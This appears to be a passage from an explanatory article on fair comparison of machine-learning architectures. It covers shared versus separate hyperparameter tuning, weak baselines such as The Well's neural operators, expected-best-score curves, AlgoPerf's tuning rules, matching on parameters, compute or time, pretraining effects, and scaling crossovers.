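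One comparison in Han's study looks like a clear case of an unfair shared recipe. Han trained a 12-step hierarchical model with 1.23 billion weights and an ordinary 4-layer Transformer with 1.28 billion, each for 10,000 updates on web text. Under what Han calls equal hyperparameters, the Transformer's loss was 0.199 nats lower (4.697 against 4.896). Han then tried eight combinations of learning rate and warm-up for each model, and the hierarchical model's best loss was 0.235 nats lower than the Transformer's (4.308 against 4.543). These gaps are substantial, since a model with a loss 0.2 nats lower gives the correct next piece of text about 22 per cent more probability, on a geometric average.

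But the "equal" runs used different learning rates, 10 × 10⁻⁵ for the Transformer and 4.08 × 10⁻⁵ for the hierarchical model. The lower rate matches a rule Han gives for the hierarchical model, which is to multiply the base rate by the square root of 2/12 because only 2 of the model's 12 steps pass gradients back during training.

The later search gives a good idea of what would have happened with a truly shared learning rate. The table shows the loss at each rate, using the better of the two warm-up lengths.

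| Learning rate (× 10⁻⁵) | Hierarchical model | 4-layer Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.62 | – |
| 3 | – | 5.77 |
| 4 | 4.92 | – |
| 8 | 4.37 | – |
| 10 | – | 4.69 |
| 15 | 4.31 | – |
| 20 | – | 4.54 |
| 30 | – | 5.00 |

The Transformer's loss was 5.77 at a rate of 3, and the hierarchical model's was lower at rates of both 2 and 4. The Transformer's loss was 4.69 at a rate of 10, and the hierarchical model's was lower at both 8 and 15. At any shared rate between 3 and 15, the hierarchical model would probably have had the lower loss. It lost the first comparison because of an adjustment intended to suit its architecture. That adjustment left its loss about 0.59 nats above its best, while the Transformer's was only about 0.15 above its own best.

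The hierarchical model's win after the search also calls for some caution. The search used one seed, while the "equal" runs used three. The lead of 0.235 nats is far larger than the standard deviation across those three seeds, which was below 0.01 for both models. But four other runs of the hierarchical model, with apparently the same settings as the winning run, finished between 4.18 and 4.23, well below that run's 4.31, so something besides the seed may have differed. The winning learning rate was also the highest that Han tried for this model, so the best rate may lie outside the range searched.

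The runs were also very short. Each update used 12 sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Even if each of the six processors handled its own batch of 12, the models saw only about 0.74 billion tokens, fewer than one per weight. In a separate run, the hierarchical model's loss fell from 4.23 to 3.90 between 10,000 and 20,000 updates, so it was far from fully trained when the models were compared. The results are reasonable evidence that the hierarchical model learns faster at the start with a suitable learning rate, but they don't show which model would be better after full training.

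### The same recipe with different inputs

Two forecasting models can share a learning rate, an input length and a search procedure and still differ in ways that have little to do with the layers their designers advertise. Moretti and colleagues make this argument in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They think that researchers often credit a new layer with gains that come from four overlooked parts of the design:

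- **Model configuration:** whether all series share one set of weights (a global model), each series has its own (local), or the model has some of both (hybrid).
- **Preprocessing and extra inputs:** how the data are rescaled, and whether the model also sees information such as the time of day.
- **Temporal processing:** how the model relates values of one series at different times.
- **Spatial processing:** how the model relates different series to one another.

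Most new architectures change the temporal processing, and their papers often leave the other choices unexplained. TimeMixer, for example, has some weights specific to each series, which Moretti and colleagues discovered by reading its code. iTransformer has none. The team trained both models in both configurations on a dataset of electricity use, with these errors:

| Configuration | TimeMixer | iTransformer |
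|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| Hybrid | 0.151 | 0.139 |

In their original configurations, TimeMixer has a slightly lower error than iTransformer (0.151 against 0.154). When both models use the global configuration, or both use the hybrid one, iTransformer wins by a much larger margin. The hybrid configuration can also increase error, as it did for iTransformer on Traffic, from 0.409 to 0.435.

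Extra inputs can create a lead in the same way. iTransformer originally used calendar information and PatchTST did not. With that setup, iTransformer clearly wins on a solar power dataset, with an error of 0.197 against PatchTST's 0.225. When both models get the calendar information, they are practically tied, at 0.197 and 0.196.

Moretti and colleagues also built simple models from standard layers, gave them the same inputs as the published models and tuned them. On electricity use, a plain network of fully connected layers had an error of 0.129, close to PatchTST's 0.125. On Weather, a linear regression fitted separately to each series had the lowest error (0.144). They attribute this to Weather's series measuring different physical quantities, which makes sharing weights between them a poor fit.

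Another test replaced the layer that lets iTransformer relate different series with one that cannot. The error barely changed on three datasets and fell from 0.208 to 0.194 on solar power. The input length was 96, so the result is evidence against the idea that iTransformer handles short inputs well by using information from other series. It remains unclear why iTransformer gained so little from longer inputs in the TSLib comparison.

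The experiments cover only four datasets and mostly a single horizon of 96, though each result averages three seeds. They are enough to show that the overlooked choices can affect results more than the choice of architecture does. Moretti and colleagues want researchers to test a new component while holding every other choice fixed, and to publish a standard form, called a model card, that lists those choices.

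They consider two objections. The first is that better datasets and consistent tuning would be enough. They answer that comparing whole models can still lead researchers to credit the wrong component. The second is that comparing whole architectures under a standard procedure has worked well elsewhere, as with ImageNet and the CASP protein structure prediction contests. They reply that such contests find a winner without explaining why it won, and that the ranking is fragile. The second objection still has force for someone who only needs the best forecast, because they can use TimeMixer with its series-specific weights without needing to know which part makes it accurate.

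Holding everything else fixed can also bias the comparison, because the fixed choices may suit one component better than another. On electricity-use data, the hybrid configuration lowered TimeMixer's error by 0.029 and iTransformer's by 0.015, so the measured gap between them depends on which configuration the experimenter fixes. Testing a component under at least two sets of fixed choices is safer.

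### When a shared recipe is the right choice

The best argument for sharing a recipe is that tuning each model separately takes a lot of compute. TSLib's search covered three depths and six widths, which makes 18 combinations for each model on each task if the team tried them all. Four input lengths raise that to 72, and four learning rates would raise it to 288. A small research group may have to choose between comparing ten architectures with one recipe and comparing two of them thoroughly.

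A shared recipe that fixes the whole procedure also lets later teams add a new model without running all the old ones again. Moretti and colleagues warn against combining new results with published ones unless the evaluation setup is identical, and a fixed procedure is the simplest way to ensure this. If each team searches in its own way, differences in search quality affect the published scores.

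A shared recipe works well for isolating one factor if it disadvantages both architectures about equally. This is most likely when they are nearly the same, for example a model with and without one extra layer, but it is still an assumption, since small changes sometimes need a different warm-up or learning rate. Repeating the comparison with two or three quite different recipes, preferably including one developed for each architecture, is a way to check this with less compute than a full hyperparameter search. If the same architecture wins by a similar margin each time, the full search is less urgent.

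Sometimes the shared setting is part of the task. If a new sensor has recorded only 96 readings, a model that needs 336 can't be used, and DLinear's poor performance with short inputs is a real weakness. The comparison becomes unfair only when someone presents it as evidence of how well DLinear performs with a longer history.

To compare the best that each architecture can do, researchers can tune every model over the same search space instead of giving them all the same settings. *CombinationTS* (2026), a framework for studying the parts of forecasting models, does this with a search space that includes input lengths of 96, 192, 336 and 512. DLinear can then use a long input while another model uses a short one. The batch size is fixed at 32 for all models, so an architecture that needs a different one would still be at a disadvantage.

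A shared search space can also favour an architecture if it contains that architecture's best settings but not a rival's. Researchers can check for this by seeing whether any model did best at the edge of the range, as Han's hierarchical model did at its highest learning rate. If one did, they should extend the range for that model before comparing it with the others.

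## Unequal tuning and weak baselines

A shared training recipe can unintentionally hold an architecture back. The opposite problem occurs when researchers tune their new architecture but compare it with an older one run at default settings, or with a score copied from an earlier paper. The older model is then a weak baseline, which scores well below what it could reach with better tuning.

When a baseline is not fully tuned, the gap between its reported score and the best score it could reach adds to the new architecture's reported lead. A shared training recipe that puts the baseline at a disadvantage has a similar effect.

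In the invented example with three learning rates, A's best score is 78 and B's is 77. Suppose A's designers try all three rates for A but run B only at the high rate, because that is the default in B's code. They report 78 against 73, and four of those five points come from not tuning B. B's designers could likewise tune B, run A only at the low rate, and report 77 against 71.

Copying a score from an earlier paper is even riskier, because the earlier team may also have trained for less time or prepared the data differently. Readers can't see these differences in the new paper, which gives only the score and a citation.

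### How a demonstration becomes a baseline

People who release a dataset usually train a few standard models on it to show that the software works and that the task is hard. They often warn readers that they made little effort to get good scores. Later authors copy these scores into their own tables for comparison but omit the warning. After several papers have done this, the scores look like established results.

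In a recent example, *The Well*, Ohana, McCabe and colleagues (2024) released 15 terabytes of physics simulations in 16 datasets, covering subjects from sound waves to exploding stars. The main task is to predict the next state of a simulation from the last few. They trained four models on 17 versions of this task. Two were neural operators, the Fourier neural operator (FNO) and a compressed version of it (TFNO), which do much of their processing on the spatial frequencies of the data. The other two were convolutional networks, the U-net of 2015 and a modernised version called CNextU-net, which combine information from neighbouring points.

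Each run had 12 hours on one processor. The team tried five learning rates for each model on each dataset and left most other settings alone. They described the baselines as "powerful but naive models employed en masse" and said that the time limit favoured faster models by design.

Researchers soon used the results as evidence about the architectures. *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence* (Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues, June 2026) discusses the Rayleigh–Taylor instability, the mixing that begins when a heavy fluid sits on top of a lighter one. It cites The Well's results as a sign that this is among the hardest systems in the collection for popular architectures. Several of the researchers had helped to create The Well, so they were familiar with its limits. They also trained their own baselines on a three-dimensional version of the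 problem, and these broke down too. Their conclusion may therefore be right, but the scores they cited came from a 12-hour demonstration.

### Retuning The Well's baselines

In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (October 2026), Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues tested how much a modest search would change those scores. They tried tens of TFNO configurations per dataset, varying the number of layers, the width, the number of frequencies kept, the degree of compression, the batch size, the learning rate and the early-stopping rule. They kept the 12-hour limit for each run, but gave the model only the latest state of the simulation, while the original baselines had received up to four.

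The retuned TFNO had a lower error than both published neural operators on 15 of the 17 tasks. On the Rayleigh–Taylor task, its error was more than 75 times lower.

That last figure, a 75-fold improvement, falls to about 1.3-fold in corrected results. In the original results, all four models had an error above 10 on the Rayleigh–Taylor task, on a scale where always predicting the average of the true values gives an error of 1. On 23 November 2026, Ohana and colleagues posted a revised table, without explaining the change, in which the two neural operators score 0.17 and 0.23. The original scores had already looked odd because the same paper listed validation errors of 0.40 and 0.23 for these two models. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the test evaluation, which more tuning would not have fixed.

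Against the revised table, the retuned TFNO wins 14 of the 17 tasks, with a largest improvement of 22-fold, so the main finding still holds. The case also shows another danger of copying scores. Pincha and colleagues did not rerun the baselines, and their most striking result relied on a score that the researchers who had published it later replaced.

The 22-fold improvement is on a task in which sound waves travel through a maze. The table compares errors on this task, using the original scores for the four baselines.

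| Model | Time limit | Error on the maze |
|---|---|---|
| FNO | 12 hours | 0.506 |
| TFNO | 12 hours | 0.506 |
| U-net | 12 hours | 0.035 |
| CNextU-net | 12 hours | 0.015 |
| TFNO, retuned | 12 hours | 0.023 |
| TFNO, retuned again | 36 hours | 0.005 |

Before the search, the neural operators looked very weak on this task. Afterwards, TFNO did better than the older U-net but worse than CNextU-net. When Pincha and colleagues raised the time limit to 36 hours and repeated the search, they chose a larger TFNO with a lower learning rate, and it had the lowest error of all the models. This doesn't show that TFNO is better than CNextU-net, which had a third of the time and a choice of only five learning rates. Nobody retuned the two convolutional networks, so the study replaced one unequal comparison with another. Pincha and colleagues acknowledge this and ask readers not to use their scores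 as benchmark targets.

The study has other limits. Each selected configuration ran with only one seed. Seed variation is unlikely to explain a 22-fold improvement, but it could account for the differences on tasks where the scores were close. The search was coarse, and 7 of the 17 selected runs were still improving when time ran out. The errors are measured over a single prediction step, and a model that is accurate for one step may still drift badly over a long simulation. The team also includes developers of neural operators, who have an interest in showing that the published scores understated how well these models perform.

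The search changed both the size of the models and how they were trained. Ohana and colleagues kept every model at about 15 to 20 million weights, and their neural operators used 16 frequencies in each direction. The retuned models used at least 32 on every task. By a rough count from the published settings, the 12-hour model for the maze was several times smaller than the original, while the one for polymer flow was tens of times larger. A bigger model therefore cannot explain the improvement on the maze, but it might explain some of the others.

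### Earlier cases

Researchers in several fields have retuned old baselines and found that a reported advance shrank or disappeared. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used an automatic tuner on the LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s, and on two newer recurrent designs. With good regularisation, the LSTM beat the newer designs on two standard text collections. Transformers soon replaced all of these models in most language work, but poor tuning was also a problem for later recurrent models such as Mamba, which Okpekpe and Orvieto found could solve recall tasks once the learning rate was right.

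*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) compared several versions of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images by trying to fool a second network. Each version got the same budget for searching over training settings. With enough search and restarts, most reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from the original 2014 GAN paper. The versions differed mainly in their training objective, so the result is evidence about training methods more than architectures. Diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise, have since replaced GANs in much of image generation.

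The Long-Range Graph Benchmark, released in 2022, tests whether models can combine information from distant parts of a network, such as a large molecule. In early results, graph Transformers did much better than older models that pass messages only between neighbours. When Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023) tuned both kinds in *Where Did the Gap Go?*, the gap disappeared on two datasets of peptides, but the Transformers kept a clear lead on two datasets made from images. In *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, Luo, Shi and Wu (2024) found that the older models, once tuned, matched or beat graph Transformers on 17 of 18 other datasets.

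In fluid simulation, the weak baseline is often a conventional numerical solver. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 articles that reported beating a standard solver and judged that 60 of them used a weak baseline. A common fault was timing the solver at much higher accuracy than the neural network achieved, which makes the solver look slow. The criticism has had some effect. In *The Seismic Wavefield Common Task Framework*, slides for a 2026 conference, Yermakov, Zhao and colleagues give weak baselines, reporting bias and the lack of hidden test sets as reasons for building a common benchmark of earthquake waves.

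In *Everyone's a Winner!*, Shehzad and Jannach (2023) showed that almost any recommendation model could outperform its competitors if it was tuned and they were not. They then tuned eight recent graph-based recommenders and several simple methods under identical conditions, and reported in 2024 that the simple methods beat all eight on the measure used for tuning.

These cases are not a random sample, because people retune baselines when a result looks suspicious, and a paper is more interesting if it shows that a gap disappears than if it confirms the gap. A team trying to show that an old model is still competitive may also tune it more carefully than the new one. The graph benchmark is probably the most informative case, because the same team tuned both the old and new models and found that part of the gap remained.

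### Expected best score after k trials

If researchers say only that they "tuned all the models", a reader cannot tell whether one model's lead would survive a larger or smaller search. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting a curve for each model that shows its expected best score at each tuning budget, meaning the number of configurations tried. The curves need no extra training because they use scores the search has already produced.

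Suppose a search has scored N configurations, and put the scores in order from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, v_N. Now draw k of the N at random without repeats. The score vᵢ is the best of the draw if it is included and the other k − 1 all come from the i − 1 scores below it. The expected best score is therefore:

E(k) = Σ vᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k)

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n, and the sum runs from i = k to N.

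In the invented example, A scored 71, 74 and 78. There are three ways to pick two of these scores, and the best scores in those pairs are 74, 78 and 78. A's expected best score from two trials is therefore 76.7, the same as B's.

| Trials | A | B | Lead without repeats | Lead if repeats are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3 | 75.3 | B by 1 | B by 1 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 76.7 | Tie | B by 0.3 |
| 3 | 78 | 77 | A by 1 | A by 0.1 |

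The last column gives the results when the same configuration can be drawn more than once, as the original formula of Dodge and colleagues assumes. Three trials then often miss the best learning rate, and A's lead almost vanishes. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) points out that this formula underestimates the expected best score. The error is small when N is much larger than k, but with three configurations it changes the result.

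The curve describes random search over one set of configurations. An expert who adjusts the settings after each run will usually need fewer trials, and a badly chosen search range will make any model look hard to tune. The right-hand end of the curve is also less reliable than it looks, because when k equals N it depends on a single score.

### AlgoPerf and the cost of tuning

The AlgoPerf competition, which compares training algorithms rather than architectures, has rules for tuning. The organisers fix a set of tasks, each with its own dataset, model and target score, and measure how long each algorithm takes to reach the target on the same hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams.

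Entrants could choose between two rulesets:

- **External tuning:** the entrant submits a search space along with the algorithm, and it must be the same for every task. The organisers draw five configurations from it, run all five and count the fastest. They repeat this five times and take the median.
- **Self-tuning:** the entrant gets no outside tuning. The algorithm can use fixed settings or adjust them as it trains, but any time it spends on this counts towards its result. In return, it has three times as long to reach the target.

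Neither ruleset in MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* lets entrants leave a setting blank for users to work out. The organisers also tuned a separate baseline for each ruleset, using NAdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser. According to the results page, the working group's chairs and their organisations could not win prize money.

The baselines were hard to beat. Under external tuning, five entries scored higher than the baseline and five lower. The winner, Distributed Shampoo, trained about 28 per cent faster than the baseline on average. Under self-tuning, Schedule-Free AdamW was the only entry to beat the baseline, by about 8 per cent. These averages are rough because they treat an algorithm that missed a target as if it had reached it just after time ran out. But the rankings were fairly stable. When Kasimbeg and colleagues removed the tasks one at a time, the winners changed in only one case.

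They also scored the self-tuning winner under the external-tuning rules, where it would have come eighth. But on the seven tasks that both could train, it was about 10 per cent faster than the external-tuning baseline, which used the best of five configurations. A better algorithm can therefore beat a decent one that was given a small tuning search, even with no search of its own.

Scoring the first round took about 49,000 hours on eight-processor machines, and an average external-tuning entry took nearly twice as long to score as a self-tuning one. Few researchers with a new method could run that much computation themselves, which is a good argument for sharing the work through a competition.

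Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) reported a second set of results in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, using nine tasks and only the self-tuning ruleset. They scored 13 entries, each of which used the same configuration on every task. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first, although it reached the target on only six of the nine tasks.

The runner-up was AdEMAMix, a newer algorithm that adds a long-term memory of past updates to AdamW, another variant of Adam. But its designers had set the memory to build up over 500,000 training steps, and the tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000. The memory was therefore barely active, and second place in effect went to a well-tuned AdamW. A version of AdEMAMix that did use its memory came twelfth. A reader who saw only that AdEMAMix came second might have credited the memory with the good result.

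Settings mattered as much for Muon, another recent algorithm. Changing only its hyperparameters raised its benchmark score from 0.31 to 0.42. A more efficient implementation, tested with the old hyperparameters, had raised it by less than 0.02.

Kasimbeg and colleagues then ran 100 configurations of each of four algorithms on all nine tasks. They scored each run by dividing the time limit by the time it took to reach the target, so 1 means the run finished just in time and 2 means it took half the time allowed. If a run missed the target, they extrapolated its progress up to twice the time limit.

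| | DiLoCo | NAdamW | Muon | AdEMAMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters searched | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Configurations with an average score of 0.2 or less | 1% | 70% | 71% | 85% |
| Best single configuration for all tasks | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Best configuration chosen for each task | 1.28 | 1.51 | 1.97 | 1.40 |

As in the invented example, the ranking of these real algorithms changes with the tuning budget. DiLoCo, which alternates between fast and slow updates, has the highest expected best score with a budget of five trials or fewer. With all 100 trials, NAdamW comes first if one configuration has to serve every task, and Muon comes first if each task can have its own. However, DiLoCo finished last in the official ranking, where each entrant had already picked a configuration.

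The same runs show why copying a baseline's settings from one architecture to another is risky. Two of the tasks train different speech-recognition models on the same recordings. With NAdamW, the best 5 per cent of configurations for one model had learning rates that barely overlapped with those for the other. The exact ranges are uncertain because this is only five configurations per model, but reusing one model's tuned learning rate for the other would probably have produced a weak baseline.

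### When equal trials are not equal

Giving each architecture the same number of trials is much better than the lopsided search in one of the SMOTE papers, but it still favours architectures with small search spaces, where each trial is more likely to find a good configuration. In the AlgoPerf experiment, about 30 per cent of NAdamW's configurations and 15 per cent of AdEMAMix's had an average score above 0.2. Five random trials would include at least one such configuration about 84 per cent of the time for NAdamW and 56 per cent for AdEMAMix.

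Giving both designs the same tuning budget is fair when the claim is about performance within a fixed budget, because extra settings mean more tuning work for the user, which Kasimbeg and colleagues say is unavoidable in practice. When the claim is about how well each design performs with its best recipe, researchers should give the design with more settings a larger budget, or keep tuning both until the results stop improving.

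The share of good configurations also depends on who set the boundaries of the search space. If 5 per cent of the configurations in a space work well, 20 random trials have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If experience lets a researcher discard half the space without losing any good configurations, the share rises to 10 per cent and the chance to 88 per cent. This improves the chance roughly as much as doubling the number of trials would, but the official budget is still 20.

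This kind of knowledge can favour either side. An old architecture has years of published recipes, so even its default settings may reflect thousands of other people's runs. In the first AlgoPerf round, only one entry could reliably train ResNet-50 to the target. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest that the search space used to set that target may have suited ResNet-50 unusually well because researchers had studied the model for so long. A new architecture has no such history, but its designers have usually run it hundreds of times before the official search begins. The Well study has a mild version of the same problem, because Pincha and colleagues searched by hand and used what they learned on some datasets to choose configurations for others.

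AlgoPerf doesn't try to count this earlier work. An entrant may spend a year on a search space, or even submit a list of five exact configurations. The rules require the same search space or list to work on every task, which makes knowledge about a single task much less useful. In the first round, the organisers also tested entries on altered versions of the tasks, which they revealed only after the entries were final. A similar competition could work for architectures. Each designer would submit a model and a search space, and the organisers would draw the configurations from that space.

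An ordinary paper can use a more modest version. Pincha and colleagues recommend that authors report which hyperparameters they varied, the ranges, the number of configurations and the compute used for the search. Authors can also add the expected-best-score curves and include the baseline's best published recipe among its trials, so that the search doesn't have to find known good settings again. The exact budget matters little if the new architecture leads along the whole curve, but if the curves cross, authors should report where.

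## Equal parameters, equal compute or equal time

Two architectures can have the same tuning budget and still differ in size, speed and the amount of data they train on. Researchers usually match the models on one of these quantities. The others then stay unequal because architectures use resources differently, so the choice of what to match can decide which model wins.

| Quantity held equal | Designs it tends to favour |
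|---|---|
| Parameters (another name for weights) | Models that use the same weights several times |
| Arithmetic operations | Models with sparse experts, which have many weights but use only some of them for each token |
| Training time | Models whose operations run in parallel and suit the hardware |
| Training tokens | Models that do more computation on each token, such as Transformers with full attention over long texts |
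| Memory while generating text | Recurrent models, whose memory stays the same size however long the text gets |
| Cost of use after training (inference) | Models that produce answers cheaply, even if training them was expensive |

Architectures can differ greatly in how much memory they need. Attention, the operation a Transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens, requires storing information about each of them. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that an ordinary attention layer needs 512 megabytes for a text of about 32,000 tokens, while their recurrent layer needs about one. Memory-saving versions of attention need between 16 and 128 megabytes.

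### A worked example

Suppose a layer has 10 million weights, does 20 million operations on each token and takes one unit of time. An ordinary model comes in three depths. A weight-sharing model has four layers and runs through them four times. A sparse model also has four layers, but each contains four experts of 10 million weights, and each token goes to only one expert per layer. Sorting tokens between experts doubles the sparse model's running time.

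| Model | Weights (millions) | Operations per token (millions) | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 4 layers | 40 | 80 | 4 | 70 |
| Ordinary, 8 layers | 80 | 160 | 8 | 75 |
| Ordinary, 16 layers | 160 | 320 | 16 | 77 |
| Weight-sharing | 40 | 320 | 16 | 75 |
| Sparse experts | 160 | 80 | 8 | 74 |

The weight-sharing model beats the ordinary one by 5 points when both have the same number of weights, but loses by 2 when both use the same number of operations or the same amount of time. The sparse model loses by 3 with equal weights, wins by 4 with equal operations and loses by 1 with equal time.

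*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) found similar reversals in real models. The Universal Transformer, which uses the same weights in every layer, performed well for its number of weights but poorly for its number of operations. The Switch Transformer, which has sparse experts, performed poorly for its number of weights but very well for its number of operations. It also performed well for its speed, unlike the invented sparse model.

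Han's hierarchical language model also reuses its weights. With 12 steps, it probably did more computation per token than the 4-layer Transformer of similar size. It beat the Transformer after tuning, but might not have done so with equal compute.

### When matching handicaps a model

The number of weights can be a poor guide to the amount of computation. An image Transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token, so larger patches mean fewer tokens to process. Dehghani and colleagues list one such model with different patch sizes. With patches 8 pixels wide, it has 86.5 million weights and does 78.5 billion operations per image. With patches 64 pixels wide, it has 95.3 million weights but does only 0.93 billion operations per image.

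Models with the same number of parameters can need very different amounts of computation. ByT5, a language model that reads text byte by byte, doesn't need the large vocabulary table that other language models have, so its designers made the rest of the model bigger to keep the number of parameters the same. But looking up a word in a table takes almost no computation, while extra layers take a lot, so ByT5 became much slower than the models it was meant to match.

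Equalising compute can also make a comparison misleading. The Perceiver IO paper compared its byte-level model with a version of BERT, an older language model, that had been shrunk to use about as much compute. This BERT had 20 million weights and 6 layers, while Perceiver IO had 425 million weights and 40 layers. Results from such a small, shallow baseline are weak evidence of how good BERT can be.

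It is also a mistake to claim that a new model is almost as good as an old one after far less training, because the old model's developers may never have tried to train it quickly. Dehghani and colleagues show the learning curves of a large ResNet on a short and a long training schedule. On the short schedule, the model reached good accuracy much sooner but finished with lower accuracy. Comparing a new model on a short schedule with an old one on a long schedule is therefore partly a comparison of schedules.

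Dehghani and colleagues recommend plotting quality against every available measure of resource use. They admit that nobody can measure running time on every kind of hardware, so they ask authors to limit their claims to the setup they tested. When no fair match exists, they suggest showing several imperfect ones.

### Hardware built for one design

Equal time seems the most practical match because people pay for time, but speed depends on much more than the architecture. In The Well's baseline experiments, runs completed from 4 to 596 passes through their data within the 12-hour limit, depending on the model and the dataset.

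Counting operations doesn't predict speed well either. *The Framework Tax* (2023) points out that some operations can run in parallel much more easily than others. Dehghani and colleagues describe a method that splits a large matrix into smaller ones. This can remove 75 per cent of a network's operations and still make the network slower, because graphics processors (GPUs) handle one large multiplication better than several small ones.

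Small details of a chip can also matter. One generation of Google's TPU chips padded the length of every input to a multiple of 128. An image model with 256 patches and one extra summary token has an input length of 257, which the chip would pad to 384, so the extra token increases the padded length by 50 per cent.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She argues that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to try anything unusual. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to Transformers. Chip designers optimise for them, which could hold back alternatives such as diffusion models for text. The advantage can also grow over time, because people use fast methods more and so put more work into making them faster.

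We can't easily test how much this has changed the course of research, because nobody can rerun the last decade with different chips. But the practical disadvantage is easy to see in linear attention, a kind of recurrent layer that replaces full attention. In theory, it needs less computation than full attention once a text is a few thousand tokens long. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, explained in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that many such layers take so long to move data in and out of memory that much of the processor sits idle. The software for running them was also less mature.

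The relative speed of two models can vary greatly with the length of the texts and the number processed at once. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared their model, which mostly uses linear attention, with one that uses full attention throughout. With a million tokens of text, their model generated each new token about six times as fast when its smaller memory needs let it process more texts at once, and 2.2 times as fast with one text at a time. With texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, the two models took about the same time to read the input.

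Someone choosing a model for existing machines should compare running times on those machines, with texts of the length they expect. To decide whether an architecture is worth developing better software for, someone also needs to know how many operations it uses and have some idea of whether those operations could run in parallel.

### Training from scratch or pretraining first

Models also need comparable starting points. The Long Range Arena is a benchmark of six tasks with long inputs, such as classifying a film review read one character at a time or a picture read one pixel at a time. Transformers did badly on it, which encouraged researchers to develop alternatives. One of the most successful was S4, a state-space model (a recurrent model with a specially designed memory). In these comparisons, each model started from random or hand-designed weights and learned only from the labels.

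In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) added a pretraining stage that used no extra data. They hid part of each training input, such as half the pixels or 15 per cent of the characters, and trained the model to fill in the gaps. Then they trained it on the labels as usual. The table shows average accuracy on the six tasks.

| | From scratch | Pretrained first |
|---|---|---|
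| Transformer | 74.28 | 86.21 |
| S4 | 86.09 | 86.75 |
| S4's lead | 11.81 | 0.54 |

Pretraining takes extra computation, so Amos and colleagues also tested two tasks with the total number of passes through the data fixed. When 40 per cent of the passes went to pretraining, S4's lead on the image task fell from 12.8 points to 2.8. On the film reviews, an 8.4-point lead for S4 became a 1.5-point lead for the Transformer. So longer training can't explain most of the change.

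A better explanation is that a model learns during pretraining much of what S4's designers built in by hand. On four of the tasks, S4 scored 8.5 points higher with its designed starting weights than with random ones when trained from scratch, but only 1.7 points higher after pretraining.

The near-tie is in an average that, as in earlier papers, leaves out a harder version of one task, with inputs of 65,536 pixels. That version needed too much computation for the Transformer, while S4 scored 67.8 per cent from scratch and 87.1 per cent with pretraining. On another long task, the Transformers could train for up to five days on four processors, instead of the usual one day on one. S4 also stayed ahead at recognising spoken commands. Its lead fell from 9.2 points to 5.0 when the models processed the recording in both directions, but hardly changed, from 9.05 to 8.96, when they processed it only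 forwards.

The older results were still accurate for models trained only on labels. But this kind of pretraining needs no new data, so most users who have enough compute have little reason to skip it. The same reasoning applies to giving language models identical fine-tuning before a test.

### When performance curves cross

A comparison at one size can mislead if one architecture improves more with size than the other. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) studied ten architectures, including the Switch and Universal Transformers, and found that the best one changed with scale.

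This makes it harder to interpret tests of small changes to an architecture. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested many published changes to the Transformer in one shared setting. Most made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were minor or came from the codebase the team used, which suggests that implementation details matter a lot. But a change that fails at one model size could still help at another.

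More recently, Merrill and colleagues trained models in seven size classes, from 60 million to 1 billion weights, on the same data with the same optimiser settings. They measured prediction error in bits per byte. A hybrid of attention and Mamba-2, a recurrent design, had lower error than the Transformer at most sizes but higher error at the largest (0.698 against 0.682).

They also varied the share of attention layers in hybrids that used another recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet. Up to 190 million weights, models with attention in one layer out of eight did at least about as well as those with one in four. From 600 million upwards, one in four was better. A team that tested only the small models might have chosen the wrong ratio for larger ones. These were single runs, so noise could account for some of the smaller differences.

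A crossing can also depend on the amount of training data or the length of the text. The main analysis in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) compares a Transformer with six hybrids at four sizes and with six amounts of training data, from 100 to 1,000 tokens per weight. It measures performance on short and long texts separately, so it can show whether a hybrid leads only early in training or only on short texts. However, its largest models have just 104 million weights outside the vocabulary table. An extra check covers two designs at 477 million, but the results still can't rule out a crossing at the sizes companies use.

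### Recent alternatives to full attention

Full attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Hybrid models replace most full-attention layers with recurrent ones, whose computation grows only in proportion to the length. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists recent examples including Qwen 3.5, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4. The Kimi Linear and Olmo Hybrid teams both compared their hybrid with a full-sized Transformer, but they defined a fair comparison differently.

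| | Kimi Linear | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 48 billion, of which 3 billion are active for each token | 7.0 billion, against 6.8 billion for the Transformer |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | About 6 trillion |
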